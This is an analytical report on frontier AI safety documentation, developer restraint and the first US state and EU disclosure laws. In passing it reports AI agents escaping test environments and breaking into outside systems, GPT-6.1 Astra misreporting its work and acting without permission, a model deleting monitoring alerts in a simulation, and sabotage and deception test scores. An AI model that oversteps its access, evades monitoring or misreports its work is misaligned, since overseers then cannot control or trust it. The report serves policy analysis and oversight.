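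The page count also depends on how a company divides its material. Anthropic's longest cards each cover two models. OpenAI described its tests of tampering with gpt-oss in a separate paper, which isn't counted in the model card's length. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 is only 21 pages long but covers several hazards that Z.ai's report left out.

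## Whether voluntary documentation has changed what developers deploy

Missing and late safety reports matter most if such reports influence what people use or what developers release, which could happen in three ways. Users might read a card and choose a safer model. Writing a card might make developers think about hazards while they can still change the model. Or a developer might delay, restrict or cancel a release because it would have to publish a bad test result or because it had publicly promised to act on one.

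An experiment that added risk information to some model cards and not others, then tracked which models people chose, would provide good evidence of whether documentation affects users' choices. To find out whether it changes developers' habits, researchers would need to compare teams that write documentation with similar teams that do not, and to examine the models as well as the documents. Release decisions are the hardest to study because nobody can rerun a release without the safety framework. The available evidence consists of the order of events, the reasons people gave, and comparisons between models or companies under different rules.

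### An experiment with 42 model cards

*What's documented in AI?* tested whether detailed model cards affect how often users download a model. In November 2022 a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card had about 600 words and took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after it got its new card. They did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, to separate the effect of the cards from any general rise or fall in downloads.

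The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads. Their other explanation, the small sample, seems better. They measured each model's downloads relative to its own earlier average, so one or two models that happened to become popular could have produced much of the 29%.

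Even a reliable increase in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. A user who reads about a serious hazard should be less likely to download the model, so the increase may only reflect a preference for models with instructions. Researchers would have to publish the same card with and without its risk section to isolate the effect of risk information. The experiment suggests that developers have a commercial reason to write a card, but that reason is just as strong if the card leaves out the hazards.

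### Nudging the people who write the cards

The best-known problem with model cards in 2022 was that developers used the name without filling in the content. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested a possible remedy called DocML in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. DocML is an extension for JupyterLab, software in which many data scientists write and run code. It lets them write the model card as they build the model and nudges them to complete the recommended sections, especially those on ethics.

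In a lab study with 16 participants, data scientists who had DocML adopted better documentation practices and considered ethical concerns more deliberately. But people in a lab know they are being watched, and the study can't show what they would do under a deadline months later. It also didn't measure whether the models became safer.

Hugging Face's card template is a weaker nudge than DocML's prompts, but the site has tried it on a much larger scale. Most of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found there in 2024 were still blank templates. DocML's prompts may work better because they appear while the author is still building the model, but the blank sections show how easily people ignore a prompt.

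Large companies seem to respond to outside scoring, since many disclosed more after seeing their draft scores in the 2025 Transparency Index. But this changed their documents, not necessarily what they deployed. A company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations tend to happen only when they help the business or the law requires them.

### Four cases of restraint

The strongest evidence that hazard testing affects deployment comes from four cases in which a developer found something worrying and held something back.

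| Model | Finding | What the developer did | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Possible help with biological weapons | Released it with stronger protections | On release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Advanced cyberattack skills | Limited it to selected partners | After deciding |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability, later confirmed | Paused some work, then released it with limits | The day after the finding |
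| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and overstepping than GPT-6 Astra | Cancelled the release | After a newspaper report |

No developer in these cases published the finding before deciding what to do about it. Publication could therefore have affected the decision only if the company expected to have to explain itself later. The developer's internal tests and framework could have affected the decision directly.

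### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework required stronger protections in that situation, so the company added filters for dangerous requests and tightened security against theft of the model. On the same day, it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without these protections because it had concluded that the model did not need them.

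This comes close to a controlled comparison. Both models had the same developer, competitors and release date, so public relations or government pressure can't easily explain why Anthropic treated them differently. The difference must come from what Anthropic believed about their capabilities and from the rule that tied protections to capabilities. Anthropic might have protected its more capable model without the rule, so the comparison can't show that the rule was necessary.

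A rule of this kind can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, later wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes this and adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 but concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them, on evidence that Stein-Perlman found weak.

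The cause is less clear for Claude Mythos. Anthropic kept the model's full cyber capability within Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme, and released a version with more safeguards to everyone else in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn called this release "deliberately more conservative".

Other companies made similar choices under different frameworks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model with looser cyber restrictions, only to vetted defenders. OpenAI also limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to approved users. Because three companies restricted access under three different frameworks, a shared cause is a more likely explanation than the wording of any one document. They may all have feared being blamed for an attack, or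 they may have copied one another. Restricting access also helps commercially, because a company can still work with important customers while attracting publicity for a model too powerful for general release.

### What stopped work on Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two reasons. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). On August 6, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had not been involved in the break-in.

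OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down. The most drastic step was to halt reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. In its September account, OpenAI described the halt as a response to the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI then took extra time for safety. The training halt was therefore mainly a reaction to an accident, and OpenAI would probably have ordered it even without a published safety framework.

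The framework is a more plausible explanation for the measures that applied specifically to Astra. On August 7, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required such monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored model. The Hugging Face incident affected all of OpenAI's models, so it cannot explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly. Astra's test results can explain the difference, and the framework set out in advance what such results would require.

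Government pressure seems to have played a smaller part. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests nobody ordered it. But the administration was developing a process for reviewing models before release, so OpenAI had a reason to appear cooperative.

OpenAI also had business reasons to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing for an expected stock market listing and had recently lost several people in senior safety and ethics roles. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought the pause was a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without it. If he is right, OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it appears to have, because it would have lost more researchers by carrying on.

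Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after accidentally receiving internet access. Anthropic said that its models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on. OpenAI, whose framework still called for a slowdown, slowed down, while Anthropic did not. This is what one would expect if frameworks influence developers' decisions, but the comparison covers only two companies, and OpenAI's incident was more serious. Anthropic's use of its report also shows that a developer can cite detailed documentation as a reason to continue.

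OpenAI did hold back, but only briefly. It restarted its large training run on August 28, and on September 3 it released Astra, 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, shortly before the model's planned October debut. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and had not done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

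OpenAI gave up something valuable, since GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. The decision was probably due largely to an internal standard. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also had an alignment test that could block a model from internal use.

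However, OpenAI did not publish a threshold that the model had to meet. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight and a way to learn how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or OpenAI made a one-off judgement, and they couldn't show that OpenAI had lowered its standards if it later released a model with similar flaws.

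Publication was not the obvious cause either. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Journal's story. OpenAI may not have wanted to publish a system card showing that its new model was more deceptive than the old one, but Jain did not give this as a reason. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to cancel. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very damaging. Because safety and profit both favored cancelling, the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

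### When commitments gave way

Cases chosen because a developer held back can't show how often developers do so. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has collected cases in which developers did not hold back. In a 2026 review for the project, Gallagher argues that developers tend not to keep commitments that conflict with a release.

The best example comes from xAI, which published a framework in August 2025 saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. xAI's position would be more convincing if its framework had included an exception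 for coding models.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The published limit seems to have had some effect. It may have led xAI to train a more honest model, or xAI may have improved the model only enough to pass this one test.

The case against Google is weaker. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On February 12, 2026, it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been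 running on a new model. If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, but it had not published them, so users could not check.

Gallagher also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI says the wording was ambiguous. In all three disputes, the company interpreted its own rules in a way that allowed the release. The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its record is as selective as a list of successes, and counting the cases in both would not give a reliable rate of compliance.

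### Changes to the commitments themselves

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first, though it may have to defend the change if the public notices. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often readers could learn of such changes from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post.

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Seven had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope or threshold, how strongly it bound the company, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

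For eight of the revisions, the company had published such an account. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account disclosed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% includes the last two rows as silent changes. The 30% figure better measures changes that a company did not mention at all. A reader who knows that "safeguard requirements" have changed has a reason to compare the two versions, even without knowing which ones became weaker.

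Some of the unannounced changes were important. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research using the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version of its framework contained only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not list this change among the 12 items in its changelog.

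Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Companies were silent, in the broader sense, on 70% of these 230 changes and on 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 306 changes exclude 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share that weakened the frameworks to about 48%. Companies therefore added some commitments while weakening others, and a count cannot show which mattered more.

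The figures also exclude five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic did not provide one for its largest revision, in which it dropped the pause pledge. In its account of that revision, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

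No second person independently checked Zhu's coding. Claude models did much of the first round of coding under Zhu's direction, and further Claude models checked the results, although some of the frameworks were written by Anthropic, which develops Claude. On the hardest judgements, about whether a company had announced a change, agreement between Zhu and two of the checking models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The overall result was more stable, with the two models putting the broad silent rate at 52% and 55% on the same sample of changes, compared with Zhu's 58%.

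Weaker wording does not show that a company released anything more dangerous. It may even be evidence that the original commitments had some effect, because a company has little reason to loosen a rule unless it expects the rule to constrain it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic supports this reading. But a rule protects the public only temporarily if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

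### How much credit documentation deserves

The evidence that documentation affects deployment is stronger for frameworks than for model cards or system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI each treated one model more strictly than others at the same time, in line with a rule the company had already published. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4 than to Sonnet 4, and OpenAI put extra controls on Astra. General concern about reputation does not easily explain either difference. It is unknown whether the companies would have followed the same rules if they had kept them private. Minutes of release meetings, or testimony from people who attended, could help settle this.

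No comparable evidence shows that the prospect of publishing a system card led a developer to hold back a model. The effect may exist, but it would be hard to see from outside, because a company that fixed a problem to avoid an embarrassing card would probably publish only the better result.

Developers have mostly shown restraint by adding safeguards, restricting access and delaying releases. Anthropic released Opus 4 and a safer version of Mythos, and OpenAI released Astra within a month of pausing work on it. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four models that its developer dropped altogether. Zeff reports that OpenAI turned instead to improving the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

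## What the first disclosure laws require and how developers have complied

Until 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework or released a model without a safety report risked little more than bad publicity. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary. California made part of this risk management compulsory on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027, and the EU has its own rules. These are separate from the rules on training data, such as California's AB 2013.

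### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires two public documents (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

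The first is a safety framework, in which a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, its protection of model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

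The second is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A smaller developer can therefore comply without mentioning a hazard. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outsiders took part, and other steps they took under the framework.

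A system card or model card that includes this information counts as the transparency report. OpenAI and Anthropic already published such cards, so the law required them to write little that was new. But it now prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes bias and sexual images of children. It also appears to exclude cyberattacks that a human closely directs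 with a model's help, although developers test for this risk.

SB 53 also does not define "summary", so a developer could meet the requirement without describing its elicitation methods or giving a human baseline. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. These conditions are sensible but easy to avoid, because a developer can leave information out of a short summary instead of redacting it.

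SB 53 would probably have affected the late reports of 2025. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but under SB 53 a release counts when outsiders can use the model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could hardly have claimed that it gave the model to all its free users mainly for evaluation. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The law defines "frontier" by the computing power used in training, and OpenAI has not published that figure, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 would have been covered. xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 would have been unlawful if the company and the model met the size thresholds.

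That last case shows the weakness of a threshold based on computing power. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer has reached it, and a developer that trains more efficiently can build a dangerous model while staying below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

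### Rules that developers write themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework and comply with it. The law does not set a threshold for any dangerous capability or require any particular test or safeguard. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that publishes nothing.

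Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says the law requires mere "disclosure of intentions". It scores the law against ten principles and finds that it lacks independent audits and any power to stop a release. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, included both. The criticism is partly unfair because large developers must also disclose test results, but the analysis is right that nobody has to verify those results.

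Binding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less and to word commitments vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to break and a breach can now lead to a lawsuit. Zhu's study of framework revisions found that companies were already weakening many of their commitments, often without announcing it. SB 53 should make unannounced changes rarer because it requires companies to justify them, though it does not require the justification to be good.

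### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

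| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework due | From the start | From the start | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

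All three states define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in the same way, and all three accept a system card as the transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

Small differences in wording may still matter. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each of the ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can verify a developer's claims more easily. This format makes the summaries easier to compare, but it does not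 make test results easier to reproduce.

The audits are the most important addition. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's documentation rules, including its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must report any material deviation, with the reasons for it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same arrangement in the signed law.

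The Future of Life Institute found no independent review of this kind at any of the nine companies it graded in 2026. An auditor in Illinois could find out whether a company ran a test it had promised. However, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a company with weak rules could pass every year.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

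The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it covers many models that those laws do not. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

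The Code has two main documents about models. The Model Documentation Form covers matters such as a model's architecture, training process, data and energy use. The AI Office can request it, and companies that build products on the model can get parts of it. Developers of models with systemic risk write a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes how they assessed and reduced the risks and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. This report goes to the AI Office. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it would help assess or reduce the risks.

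In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It does not promise to publish this documentation, so outsiders may not see it. Such conditions are close to the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three 2025 reports they examined.

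OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in late 2026, that exception could apply often.

### Which documents the public can see

| Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework (three states) | The public, with redactions |
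| Transparency report (three states) | The public, with redactions |
| Audit report (Illinois) | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| Assessments of risk from internal use (three states) | State officials only |
| Reports of critical safety incidents (three states) | State officials only, with anonymised totals published each year |
| Model Documentation Form (EU) | The AI Office on request; companies building on the model, in part |
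| Safety and Security Model Report (EU) | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Training-content summary (EU) | The public |

The confidential documents cover some of the hazards that outsiders find hardest to assess. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and OpenAI's worst incident of 2026 happened inside the company. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The exemption is reasonable because the summaries may describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from comparing them with a company's public statements.

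Developers may not have to report some serious incidents even to the state. Three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the agents' behaviour met every part of the fourth definition, which is debatable.

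### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required for such a model.

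The safeguards in question are meant to catch a misaligned model, one that deceives its developer or works against its instructions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table with one column for the risks at each level and another for the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires:

- security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard;
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
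- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment.

OpenAI replied that it needed the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy and therefore did not require the safeguards, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

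The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the risks column, to introduce a description of how an autonomous model might get past OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, because a safeguard has little purpose if the risk it addresses cannot arise, but the Midas Project's interpretation is more natural. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the dispute, interpreted the table the same way as the Midas Project, although it added "probably".

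The question is harder because another table in the framework, under long-range autonomy, which OpenAI was still researching, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any category. This requirement could apply to every model with High capabilities, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. Under the first interpretation, OpenAI would have needed a report for GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it had long-range autonomy, because the model was High in both biology and cybersecurity.

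Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on the model's lack of autonomy, and the system card has evidence for both sides. Irregular, the outside testing company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. But OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. Evading detection was part of the exercise, so this shows skill rather than bad intentions, but misalignment safeguards have to withstand that skill.

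Apollo Research, which also tested the model, gave it an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made that kind of argument in its reply to the Midas Project. Apollo's tasks did not directly test long-range autonomy, because they were short and Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy either and, according to Nolan, relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

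Establishing a violation also requires evidence that OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally, because the rule applies to that use and not to the public release. OpenAI very likely used its best coding model widely, but outsiders cannot tell how widely, and any assessment of that use it sent to the state would be confidential. An employee could disclose the extent of use, since SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

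The Midas Project has the better case on the text, but the public evidence does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes a justification. An explanation in a system card is a poor substitute because it lets a company interpret a rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. If a court rejected OpenAI's interpretation and found that it had failed to follow its framework, good faith might not help much, because the law's good-faith exemption covers only misleading statements.

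Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use. The incident shows why such safeguards matter for models that the public cannot yet use, though it is not evidence of what OpenAI had in place in February.

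### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code. OpenAI also continues to use its Preparedness Framework, which covers, among other things, practices that go beyond what the law requires.

This division may have made OpenAI's firmest promises harder to enforce. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability, and to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework contains neither rule. It promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't tie any to a particular level. California could still sue over a misleading statement about the Preparedness Framework. But if OpenAI merely failed to follow that framework, the company could argue that SB 53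 binds it only to the Frontier Governance Framework.

The newer framework sorts risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes tiers from 1 to 3 for three of them. The upper tiers for cyberattacks and weapons repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. However, OpenAI designed those levels for harms involving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths. A model might therefore be able to contribute to an incident that SB 53 covers without reaching the upper tiers.

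### The September dispute over risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three more times, when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had not assigned any of the three releases a tier in any category. The Midas Project was especially concerned that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control when its agents had recently escaped from a test environment.

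OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This description plays down the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had named as its framework under the law. OpenAI has to follow that document if it is the company's legal framework.

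OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", whereas Forlini describes a promise to give every new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI's commitment is therefore less clear than the allegation implies, and the strength of the allegation depends on the category.

| Category | What the framework contains | What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
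| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | A Critical rating, which matches tier 3 |
| Weapons | Three tiers | A High rating for biology and chemistry, which matches tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tier, but long sections on alignment and monitoring |

For cyberattacks and weapons, the absence of the tiers matters little, because anyone who compares the two frameworks can translate the ratings, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives detailed results on both subjects. Forlini reports that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories, but at most the names don't match.

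The complaint about manipulation is weaker still. OpenAI had never defined a tier for manipulation, so it could not assign one, and it had said openly that it was at an early stage and preferred to rely on monitoring after release. California does not count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so it matters mainly for the EU's Code.

OpenAI stated without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires OpenAI's transparency report to summarise the assessments the company makes under its framework. If OpenAI made this estimate, a summary should have been public by the release date; otherwise, the company may have failed to follow its own framework.

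The GPT-6 Astra card's long sections on alignment and monitoring are relevant, but they report test results rather than a conclusion about the level of risk. This weakens what would be OpenAI's best answer, that the card already contains the summary under another name. Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can do an expert's work on long projects and reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its reasoning. Readers of the card would have to decide for themselves whether GPT-6 Astra fits that description, although the framework led them to expect that judgement from OpenAI.

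This dispute is less about dangerous conduct than the February one, which concerned a missing safeguard. A tier number for GPT-6 Astra would not have triggered any specific protection, but it would have given the public a clear statement to compare with later evidence, such as the supply-chain attacks the UK AI Security Institute reported two weeks after the Midas Project's allegation.

### Enforcement and early effects

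The Midas Project can draw attention to a possible violation but cannot sue over it. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. A finding against OpenAI would cost it little directly, since penalties for three violations would total at most $3 million, a fraction of the maximum European fine for one. But a ruling would show other companies how literally a court will interpret their frameworks.

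European enforcement has so far concerned how companies contain their models more than what they publish about them. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

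It is hard to tell whether the laws have improved safety reports. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is clearly better than its 2025 card for o3 because it gives thresholds for its biology tests and explains where they came from. But the EU's rules arrived in the same period, the models became more dangerous, and outside researchers had asked for these details. A fair comparison would score reports from before and after January 2026 against the same checklist. It would also include companies below SB 53's $500 million threshold, whose reports should have changed less if the law caused the improvement.

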